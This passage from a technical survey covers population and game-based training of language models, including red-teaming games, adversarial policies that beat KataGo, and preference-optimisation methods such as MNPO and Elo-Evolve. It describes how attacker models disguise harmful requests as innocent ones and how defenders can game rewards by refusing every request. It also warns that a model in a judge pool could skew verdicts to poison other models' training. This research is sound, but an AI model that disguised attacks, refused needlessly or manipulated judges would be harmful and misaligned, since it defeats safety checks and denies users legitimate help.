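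Filling in the table takes much more computation as policies are added. Twenty policies in a symmetric game make 190 distinct pairings, each of which needs enough games for a reliable average. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the largest part of the method's computation.

Step 2 can use any rule for choosing the mixture, and Lanctot and colleagues show that older methods amount to particular choices. If the population holds one copy each of A, B and C, the choices compare as follows:

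| Method | Mixture the next policy trains against | Strongest rival's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response, if B is newest | Always B | 90% (A) |
| Fictitious play | One third each | 56.7% (A) |
| Double oracle | 1/7 A, 2/7 B, 4/7 C | 50% |

A new policy trained against the equilibrium mixture gets no practice against policies that the mixture leaves out. When the population is A and C, for example, the equilibrium uses only C, so the next policy never plays against A. Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained this way may generalise badly to opponents outside the equilibrium, and they give every member of the population a minimum share of the games.

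A league is a looser arrangement. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, trained against past versions of its agents and against "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studied its final league of 900 agents. Leagues have no general convergence guarantee, but the developer can direct some opponents at particular weaknesses before the payoff table shows a need for them.

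### When the best response is only approximate

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) states that PSRO with the equilibrium mixture converges to an equilibrium of the full two-player zero-sum game if every best response is exact. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce exact best responses. The paper defines an approximate best response as a trained policy that does at least as well as the policy it started from, so a policy that training left unchanged would qualify.

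Suppose each trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible win rate. PSRO stops when the new policy wins no more than half its games, so at that point no rival can win more than $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. The guarantee weakens gradually as $\varepsilon$ grows, but nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without already knowing the true best response. In the example, suppose the population is A and C and training never tries B. Training finds nothing better than C, so PSRO stops with a payoff table that looks exactly like an equilibrium, even though a rival that answers B wins 60% of the time.

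*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that training still converges eventually when players' responses are poor, as long as each player keeps adding novel policies. For a language model, that could take more policies than anyone could train.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of the responses can matter. The game was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who chooses at random can't be exploited. Standard PSRO, which learns its best responses by reinforcement learning, lost to a set of 43 hand-written programs by 109 points on average, and by 423 to the program that beat it most heavily. Hennes and colleagues then kept the same outer loop but had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the best responses as code. With an evolutionary search to refine the code,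 the worst loss fell to 25 points.

PSRO's equilibrium guarantees are also limited to two-player zero-sum games, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) observes. They therefore don't cover the general-sum attack game that Paulus and colleagues use, however good the best responses are.

### Three kinds of diversity

Papers on population training often recommend "diverse" opponents, and the word covers three separate properties.

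- Diversity of wording means that the policies produce different text. One can measure it by how few short word sequences their outputs share.
- Diversity of strategy means that the policies go about the task differently, for instance by answering a medical question with a direct recommendation or with questions about symptoms. Measuring this requires some way of classifying behaviour.
- Diversity of payoffs means that the policies get different results against the same opponents. Each policy has a row in the payoff table, $\big(P(\pi_i \succ \pi_1), \dots, P(\pi_i \succ \pi_n)\big)$, and two policies differ in this sense when their rows differ.

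Any of these can occur without the others. Two paraphrases of C are worded differently but have the same row if the judge treats them alike. Two attackers with unrelated strategies might succeed against exactly the same defenders. Two attacks that look almost identical to a person can have very different success rates against a given model.

The third kind matters most for the equilibrium guarantee because the solver uses only the payoff table. Even a policy with a new row may add nothing. For example, a policy that gives answer A half the time and answer C half the time wins 60% against A, 65% against B and 40% against C. No single answer has that row, but it is the average of the rows for A and C, so a population that contains both can already reproduce it by mixing them. Payoff diversity also depends on which opponents are in the table. Two policies with identical rows may score differently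 against a new opponent, which is a reason to want different strategies even when they currently score the same.

### The spinning top

The number of opponents needed depends on the game's structure. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that many games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, widest in the middle, and narrow again near the strongest play.

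They measured the shape by computing an equilibrium of the payoff table, setting aside the strategies it uses as the first "Nash cluster", and repeating this with the remaining strategies. The size of each cluster gives the width at that level. For board games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, they sampled roughly 1,000 agents per game, including agents that tried to lose, and found the predicted shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in one billion chess games between people. Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields, did not have this shape because its clusters kept growing as skill increased. Theorists study Blotto, but few people play it.

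This shape affects how many opponents training needs. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster. In the three-answer example, A, B and C make up a cluster, so an answer that beat all three would be a real improvement. If the population contained only C, B would beat it without being an improvement. In simulations, small populations went round in cycles, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost every spinning-top game. A system that starts strong also needs fewer opponents, because the top is already narrowing at that level.

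Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape in their StarCraft data partly reflects how the agents were trained and may not be the shape of the game itself. The agents came from AlphaStar's league, where each generation learned to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents looked as though designed to lose.

### The Red Teaming Game

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Game*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) claim that red teaming of language models has the spinning-top shape, and they use this to argue for training with populations. They describe their work as the first to study red teaming of language models as a game.

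Their solver is PSRO with a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all with 3 billion parameters. An attacker and a defender hold a three-round conversation. The first attack comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A toxicity model trained on human safety judgements scores each response, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. The attacker also earns a bonus for output that differs in meaning from earlier attackers' output. Their convergence proof requires this bonus to fade to zero. Ma and colleagues instead measured diversity by overlap in short word sequences, which is closest to diversity of wording.

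Over 15 iterations, exploitability (also called the duality gap in zero-sum games) fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Such estimates rely on trained opponents, so the true figure could be higher. Attack success on the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%, then settled at about 10% in the later rounds. Safety training somewhat reduced helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, but the loss was smaller when conversations ran to three rounds or more.

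An attacker trained against one fixed defender beat that defender easily but lost to a defender from the population. Likewise, a defender trained against one fixed attacker beat that attacker but lost to one from the population. An attacker from the twelfth iteration of population training also did well against models it had not trained against. By the third round, it succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat-3.5, compared with 19% for an attacker trained on a single defender. Against the much larger Llama-2-70B, the rates were 13% and 3%. But an attacker from the fifth iteration did no better than the single-defender attacker against several models. The toxicity model that set the rewards also scored these tests, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's quirks.

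There is much less evidence for the claim about the spinning top. Ma and colleagues report that the variance and the standard deviation of the payoffs rose and then fell during training. These are one piece of evidence, since the variance is the standard deviation squared. Neither measures cycles, because payoffs could spread out and then narrow in a game without cycles if the players improved at different speeds and then levelled off. Finding the width of the top would require Nash clusters, or at least a count of cycles in the payoff table. The reported grid of attackers against defenders mostly shows later attackers doing better and later defenders holding out better, as would happen if the players were simply becoming more skilled. The warning about AlphaStar's league applies here too, because every policy came from the training process. The experiments give some support to using several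 opponents, but the shape of the game remains unknown.

### A warning from Go

A Go program can play extremely well without being robust. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move, which was enough to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

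The adversary is bad at Go. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a trap that amateurs avoid. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles fade among the strongest players. The theorem about Nash clusters still holds, since it guarantees only that a stronger cluster as a whole does not lose to a weaker one. An individual strategy can still lose to a much weaker one. But a survey of sampled strategies could easily miss an opponent this specialised.

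KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had been much extended by then. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another defence used a different type of neural network, but a retrained adversary won 78% of games at the same search level.

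The third defence is the closest to co-training. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Successful attacks then took more computing power but were still possible. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker, trained after it, won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker that had never seen the intermediate defenders used under 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

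All nine attackers used some version of the ring trap. The versions look much the same to people, but a defence against one often failed against the next. The attackers therefore had payoff diversity but hardly any diversity of strategy. Nine rounds produced a rather narrow set of opponents partly because each attack took so long to find, with the attack side using 18 times as much computing power as the defence side. Both groups of researchers suggest PSRO as a possible remedy, but neither tested it. The Go results are therefore strong evidence against relying on self-play or a short series of similar attackers, but weaker evidence against large populations.

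The problem is harder for language models for several reasons. A Go opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas a user can type anything. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no inherent trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, while a language model can become safer by refusing requests needlessly. The rules of Go also determine who won, so the defender learns from correct results, but a language model has to learn from a judge that makes mistakes.

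A hosted chatbot may be easier to defend than the Go programs were, because the Go experiments gave the attacker a fixed target and unlimited practice games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. The operator of a chatbot could do this by watching for repeated attempts. This would protect the service but not make the underlying model more robust, and it would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

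## Training against a population of rival answers

The Go programs lost to opponents unlike any they had practised against, which is a reason to train against a wider range. In preference games, researchers have done this by adding earlier checkpoints of the model or separate models as opponents. Both approaches have raised benchmark scores, but it is harder to show that the extra opponents caused the gains.

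The main example of the first approach is *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO) by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They argue that methods such as INPO train against one opponent at a time, while real preferences come from many annotators, criteria and reward models. They expect a single opponent to cause oscillation and narrow exploration.

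### A game with more than two players

In MNPO, $n$ policies answer the same prompt, and player $i$ tries to maximise

$$J_i = P\big(\pi_i \succ \{\pi_j\}_{j \neq i}\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term could mean either the chance that the player's answer beats all the others at once or the player's average win rate against the others one at a time. Wu, Huang and colleagues write the objective the first way, with a judge that compares one answer with a whole group. But they also describe it as an average, and their algorithm uses the average.

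Adding players can change the equilibrium if the winner has to beat everyone, as in the game Cai and Zheng designed for offering users several answers. Wu, Huang and colleagues say that symmetry between the players ensures they all use the same policy at equilibrium. Cai and Zheng point out that their game, which has no KL term, may also have equilibria in which the players differ. For example, suppose 51% of users prefer X, 49% prefer Y, and identical answers share a win equally. With three players, two can answer X and one can answer Y. The X players each win 25.5% of the time and the Y player wins 49%, and none would gain by switching.

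If the payoff is the average win rate against the other players, the Nash policy from the two-player game is also an equilibrium for any number of players, because the best response to nine copies of a policy is the same as the best response to one. Adding players can therefore change how training reaches the target policy, but not the target itself.

The proposed update is

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} P\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

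The first factor is the geometric mean of the opponents' policies. If one opponent gives an answer 40% of the time and another gives it 10% of the time, the geometric mean is 20%. An answer therefore tends to stay rare if any one opponent almost never gives it. The second factor makes an answer more likely if it has a high average win rate against the opponents.

Wu, Huang and colleagues state that the average policy over $T$ steps comes within an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ of equilibrium, as long as all players share one judge. They start from a base policy such as the reference model. But if every player starts from the same policy, the geometric mean of the opponents is the current policy, and the update reduces to the multiplicative weights rule for two-player self-play. The players remain identical after each step, so the number of players $n$ never affects the update, and the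 guarantee is the one that two-player methods already had. It also covers only the average policy, and only the game without the KL term, because the update contains no pull towards the reference model.

If the players start from different policies, the standard proof doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that each player updates its own previous policy. This formula instead starts from the opponents' policies.

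### What the past policies do

In practice, MNPO trains one model, and its earlier checkpoints take the place of the other players. In its squared form, the loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$ is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2}\lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - c\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the previous checkpoint, the $\lambda_j$ are weights, and $c$ is a target gap. Suppose the log ratio in favour of the winner is 0.2 under the current policy and −0.1 under the previous checkpoint, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.11. With $c = 0.5$, training aims for a log ratio of 0.61, at which the winner would be about 1.8 times as probable as the loser.

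Many existing methods fit this pattern, including the popular direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

| Method | Policies in the sum | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Starting model | Unlimited |
| IPO | Starting model | Fixed |
| SPPO | Current policy | Depends on the estimated win rate |
| INPO | Current policy and starting model | Fixed |
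| MNPO | Current policy and earlier checkpoints | Chosen by the developer |

DPO replaces the squared loss with a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so the target gap is effectively infinite. SPPO fits this form only loosely, because its loss applies to one answer at a time, whereas the squared loss applies to pairs.

By this count INPO is a three-player method, and Wu, Huang and colleagues list it as one, although they also criticise it as restricted to two players. Their main MNPO result also has three players, so its formula uses the current policy and the checkpoint before it. In the second iteration that earlier checkpoint is the starting model, so MNPO and INPO use the same two policies. Their policies differ only in the third iteration. The methods also differ in their weights and targets.

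The past policies also never compete. The current policy writes both answers in each pair, and the judge compares them with each other. A past policy contributes only the probability it would have given to those answers. The policy that best fits the loss is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \prod_{j}\pi_{t-j}(y)^{\lambda_j}\; e^{2c\,P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

The exponent contains the win rate against the current policy only. In fictitious play and PSRO, a new policy's payoff depends on how well it does against old policies, so the payoff falls if an old policy can easily beat it. MNPO's loss keeps the new policy close to the old ones, as the KL term does with the reference policy, but it doesn't penalize the new policy for losing to old ones.

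In an appendix to the MNPO paper, Wu, Huang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about another variant, in which the "opponents" are separate language models. They show that its loss corresponds to maximising reward with a KL penalty for moving away from each of these models. They compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a model learns by imitating teachers.

### One judge or several

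A second version of MNPO gives each player its own judge. Each player writes pairs of answers, its judge picks the winner of each pair, and the player then updates its policy. This produces several trained models instead of one.

This version has no convergence guarantee because the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. For example, one judge might prefer A to B 70% of the time, while another prefers B to A 60% of the time. If the first judge's player answers A and the second judge's player answers B, their payoffs add up to 1.3. Wu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the game becomes general-sum and leave its theory to future work.

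They compared two and three players with separate judges on AlpacaEval 2:

| Player's judge | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 55.43 | 57.63 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 54.25 | 56.01 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 55.71 | 59.64 |

The third player improved all three scores, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. But the player judged by ArmoRM did hardly better than the shared-judge version of MNPO, which also used ArmoRM and scored 57.27. The player judged by Athene did best, but there was no shared-judge run using Athene, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the population and how much from a better judge.

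### The Gemma experiment

The main experiment used the shared-judge version. Wu, Huang and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it for three iterations on prompts from a set of about 60,000. ArmoRM, a reward model, stood in for people. GPT-5-mini then evaluated the results:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
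|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

MNPO came first on all three benchmarks. It beat INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. Longer answers may explain part of the larger lead on Arena-Hard, whose score, unlike AlpacaEval's, doesn't correct for answer length. With Llama-3-8B as the starting model, MNPO reached 42.94% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.48% for INPO and 24.80% for the starting model.

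Wu, Huang and colleagues note that their model beat GPT-5 on Arena-Hard, where GPT-5 scored 41.42%. But the Gemma model also beat GPT-5 before they trained it. A 9-billion-parameter model from 2024 is far less capable than GPT-5, so this result casts doubt on using the scores to compare the quality of different model families. Comparisons among versions of Gemma are probably more reliable.

Scores on the academic tests barely changed. The average across seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense rose from 70.28 for the starting model to 71.08. Without GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the average rose by only 0.1 points. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 70.75 to 70.26.

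MNPO had the highest average on mathematics and code, at 48.10 against 47.33 for SPPO. Wu, Huang and colleagues emphasise that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its score of 3.33% means one correct answer out of 30.

The paper reports no safety tests in its main tables or appendix, so the experiment provides no evidence about attack success or over-refusal. The paper bases the claim of "more robust alignment" in its conclusion on general benchmarks.

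### Whether the lead is more than noise

Wu, Huang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three runs, each scored by three evaluators. They don't name the benchmark, but the scores closely match AlpacaEval.

| Evaluator | INPO | MNPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 49.30 ± 0.95 | 54.05 ± 1.58 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.78 ± 0.14 | 49.21 ± 0.14 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.16 ± 0.06 | 57.20 ± 0.09 | 1.04 |

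The lead is much larger than these spreads, and it holds with all three evaluators. But the starting model also has a spread (±0.18 with GPT-5-mini), even though it received no further training, which suggests that the runs repeated only the evaluation. If so, the spreads don't include the variation from retraining with a different random seed, which could easily be larger.

The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Both models answered the same questions, which reduces the error in the difference between their win rates, but a one-point lead could still depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

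Tuning may matter more than either. Wu, Huang and colleagues searched over six values for the weights on past policies and five for the step size, but ran INPO with the settings Zhang and colleagues had chosen for their own experiments in the original INPO paper. INPO is a special case of the MNPO loss, so a wider search within the same family would probably find a better setting even if extra opponents contributed nothing.

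### Cycles or regularisation

Wu, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to MNPO's ability to handle diverse and cyclic preferences. But cycles can't explain it in the main experiment, because ArmoRM gives each answer a single score and the answer with the higher score wins. Without the KL term, the equilibrium is then the same policy that ordinary reward maximisation aims for.

Giving each player a separate reward model doesn't change this. A majority vote among three reward models could produce a Condorcet cycle, but each player learns only from its own reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also couldn't have shown better handling of cycles, because they compare every model with a fixed baseline.

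A more plausible explanation is that averaging over past policies acts as a regulariser, which limits how far each update moves the model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts several two-player methods into a common framework that makes the similarity easier to see. For example, a later method replaces the blended opponent in Nash-MD with an older copy of the policy, refreshed only occasionally. Both methods restrain training with a policy that changes more slowly than the current one.

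In the earlier three-answer example, averaging makes training more stable but doesn't make it converge. Under multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$, a small deviation from equilibrium doubles about every 120 steps as the policy spirals outwards. If each update starts from an equally weighted geometric mean of the last two policies, doubling takes about 820 steps. A fixed reference policy, as in INPO, can stop the spiral.

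Wu, Huang and colleagues tested different numbers of players on AlpacaEval:

| Players | Policies in the loss, by the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 53.32 |
| 2 | Current policy | 54.34 |
| 3 | Current policy and one checkpoint | 57.27 |
| 4 | Current policy and two checkpoints | 57.42 |

Training with one player, and so no opponent, beats the starting model by 3.2 points. The third player adds 2.9 points, but INPO, which also has two policies in its loss, scored 56.09, so an existing method already achieved more than half of that gain. SPPO scored 55.97 with only one policy in its loss, so the number of players is a poor guide to the score. The fourth player adds almost nothing, but a three-iteration run has enough checkpoints for four players only in its last iteration, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger populations.

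These results are consistent with the regularisation account but don't prove it. A direct test would compare MNPO with a version that has the same policies in its loss but also makes the current model's answers compete against those policies' answers. It would also include a comparison with a single reference policy, tuned as carefully as the group.

Some evidence from other games suggests that regularisation can replace a population. *NashPG* (2025) tests a method that repeatedly refines its regularisation, and finds that PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play often converged more slowly than methods based on regularisation, and in some games ended further from equilibrium. The games were standard benchmarks, such as small versions of poker, where the strategies are much simpler than a language model's answers.

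### Training against separate models

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, to compete against Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the system picks one opponent, and a judge (Qwen3-14B) compares each of the policy's answers with the opponent's. An answer earns 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

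The system chooses opponents by Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. If $R(\pi)$ is the policy's rating and $R(M_k)$ is opponent $k$'s, the chance of choosing that opponent is

$$p(M_k) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{|R(\pi) - R(M_k)|}{T}\right)$$

The policy starts with an Elo rating of 1350, and the opponents start at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 200$, the policy initially meets them 79%, 18% and 4% of the time. As wins raise its rating, it meets the higher-rated opponents more often. Zhao and colleagues avoid Bradley–Terry in the reward but still rely on it to choose opponents, because Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

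They also ran the same method with each opponent on its own, which is the most useful comparison here. After 500 training steps, the results were:

| Opponents | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.35 | 33.59 | 7.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B only | 48.20 | 35.84 | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B only | 51.18 | 35.55 | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B only | 46.46 | 34.26 | 7.86 |
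| All three, by Elo | 51.18 | 38.03 | 7.82 |

The pool only tied with the best single opponent on the raw win rate. It led by 2.2 points after the correction for length, but its MT-Bench score was the lowest, slightly below the starting model's. A model trained to maximise a conventional reward score reached 49.01% and 37.41% on the two AlpacaEval measures, and the pool beat it by only 0.6 points after the length correction.

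Zhao and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. The length-corrected scores of the single-opponent runs varied by one to three points between checkpoints, which is about the size of the pool's advantage. At step 300, the pool's lead over the best of the three single opponents was 0.04 points on this measure. The pool is still practical because developers don't need to know beforehand which opponent will work best.

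A stronger opponent doesn't always produce better answers either. In another run, the policy trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much weaker model. At step 300, it scored 37.52% after the length correction, compared with 35.02% for the policy trained against the pool. Training against the much larger Llama-3.1-70B raised the raw win rate to 47.83% by step 500, but the corrected score was 31.86%, below the starting model's. This suggests that the policy won partly by writing longer answers. Answers more than 300 words longer than the opponent's earned no reward, but longer answers within that limit could still win.

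The setting $T$ determines how strongly the system favours evenly matched opponents:

- At $T = 20$, the policy met almost exclusively its closest rival in rating. It reached the highest Elo rating of the three settings, about 2400, but its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% around step 900.
- At $T = 200$, the changes of opponent were gradual and the rating reached about 2300.
- At $T = 2000$, the policy met all three opponents about equally often. It ended with the lowest rating, about 2000, and did consistently worse on AlpacaEval.

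The run with the highest rating inside the game later had the largest drop in performance outside it. Training equally against every opponent also worked less well than moderately favoring close ones, at least with this pool.

The opponents were frozen, and the system generated their answers in advance, so Qwen3-8B could not have gotten worse during training. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless give this as the reason for the fall at $T = 20$ and the pool's weak final MT-Bench score. The score of the policy trained against Qwen3-8B did fall, from 8.15 at step 300 to 7.86 at step 500. The policy may have learned to exploit that opponent or the judge, but the experiment does not separate the two. The judge was fallible, agreeing with expert ratings on only 55% to 64% of pairs of creative writing samples.

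### Opponent selection and the size of the pool

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains every model in the pool, whereas Elo-Evolve trains only one. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. Here the leader is an algorithm that chooses instructions, and the followers are language models. Two models answer the chosen instruction, and the others score both answers. Scores from models with better records in past duels count for more. The models then learn from the results through DPO or GRPO.

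The leader learns which instructions are worth repeating. It receives more reward when an instruction is difficult but not impossible, and when the gap between the two scores is close to a target that shrinks during training. Each of the 64 instructions keeps at least a 0.3% chance of selection in each duel. In the mathematics run that Hahn and colleagues examine, the leader chose almost uniformly for the first five of eight iterations. By the end, the five instructions it favoured most had about 1.6 times the weight they would have under uniform choice.

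Hahn and colleagues tested pools of nine, eight and four models on 12 benchmarks. They mainly compare their method with Sparta Alignment, an earlier system that also uses duels and peer judges but picks instructions uniformly and trains only with DPO.

| Pool | Sparta (DPO) | Stackelberg (DPO) | Stackelberg (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| Eight academic models | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
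| Four general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

The GRPO version of the Stackelberg method improves on Sparta by 2.1% to 7.4%. When both systems use DPO, the difference ranges from a 4.6% gain to a 0.5% loss, so much of the GRPO version's advantage comes from the training algorithm. Because both systems use a population, even a clear win for the Stackelberg method would be evidence about choosing instructions, not about the value of many opponents.

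Two smaller experiments look at the opponents more directly. Both used the pool of academic models and MATH, a set of competition problems on which a single-model baseline scored 85.7%. In the first, Hahn and colleagues changed how the system matched opponents by reputation:

| Gap between opponents' reputations | Training iterations | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows during training | 2 | 87.8% |
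| Always as small as possible | 2 | 87.5% |
| Shrinks during training (the default) | 8 | 86.5% |
| Always as large as possible | 2 | 86.1% |

The default came third despite four times as much training. Hahn and colleagues caution that the results can't be compared directly because the numbers of iterations differed. The test also has only 956 problems, so each score has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points, and none of the differences is clear.

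In the second experiment, pools of four, six and eight models scored 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a large pool may dilute the competition each model faces, but these differences are also within the margin of error. The experiment did not include a pool with a single rival, which would be difficult to arrange because the method needs at least one more model to act as judge.

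Evidence on whether the gains transfer to other tasks is hard to interpret. Models trained on HumanEval, a coding test, did no better on it than the best untrained model in the pool, at 79.0%. Yet a model trained only on mathematics scored 97.4% on HumanEval, and its score on MBPP, another coding test, rose from 63.9% to 96.3%. No method in the main comparison exceeded 70% on MBPP with any pool. The high scores seem more likely to come from a difference in how the evaluations were run than from a real improvement in programming.

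Using the players as judges also creates a risk that training against frozen opponents with an outside judge avoids. Hahn and colleagues warn that someone who controlled one model could manipulate duels to raise its reputation, skew the verdicts and introduce harmful preferences into the other models' training data. Weighting judges by reputation protects only partly against this, because a hostile model that had inflated its reputation would gain more influence.

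## Attacker and defender games and what their equilibrium guarantees

In the attack game, where the opponent writes the prompt, the main theorem guarantees a defender that responds safely to every prompt, but this guarantee depends heavily on the rules of the game.

### One round of the game

1. The system draws a seed, which is a plain request with the label "harmful" or "harmless".
2. The attacker, a language model, rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent or an innocent one look harmful.
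3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds.
4. A judge scores the response, and training updates one or both players.

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, both players also reason before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The defender receives the rest unchanged, so it also practices on plain requests.

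The rewrite has to keep the seed's meaning, or the attacker can exploit the scoring. Given a harmless seed, it could write a harmful request, and if the score depends on the seed's label, the defender's correct refusal would count as a needless refusal. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker when a classifier gives the rewrite the same label as the seed. This check is loose, because a rewrite can change the subject completely and keep its label. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, is stricter and has a judge compare the rewrite's meaning with the seed's.

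The game also needs harmless seeds, as the Self-RedTeam rewards show. The defender gains or loses $r_{\text{harm}}$ depending on whether its response is safe. It also gains or loses $r_{\text{refusal}}$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. With both set to 1 for illustration, the totals are:

| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | +2 | 0 |
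| Gives a safe answer | 0 | +2 |
| Gives a harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would average 2, the highest possible score. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart still averages 2. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which each batch of defender training includes harmless requests from a separate dataset.

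An earlier system had no such protection. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained two separate language models in alternation, with an attacker $\mu$ and a defender $\pi$ playing for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - R_{\text{div}}(x)\big]$$

In their safety experiments, $r$ was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was safe, and $R_{\text{div}}$ rewarded the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. This payoff does not penalise needless refusals, so a defender could do as well as possible by refusing every request.

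### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified game. The judge gives an unsafe response a score of −1 and a safe one a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the average score when attacker $\pi_A$ plays defender $\pi_D$.

The theorem is that at any Nash equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

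1. A defender that always refuses scores 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender is a best response to $\pi_A^*$, so it does at least as well, and $V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge 0$.
2. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker that sent $x_0$ every time would hold the defender's average to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker is a best response to $\pi_D^*$, so it does at least as well as that attacker, and $V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le -1$.
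4. Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other, so there is no such prompt.

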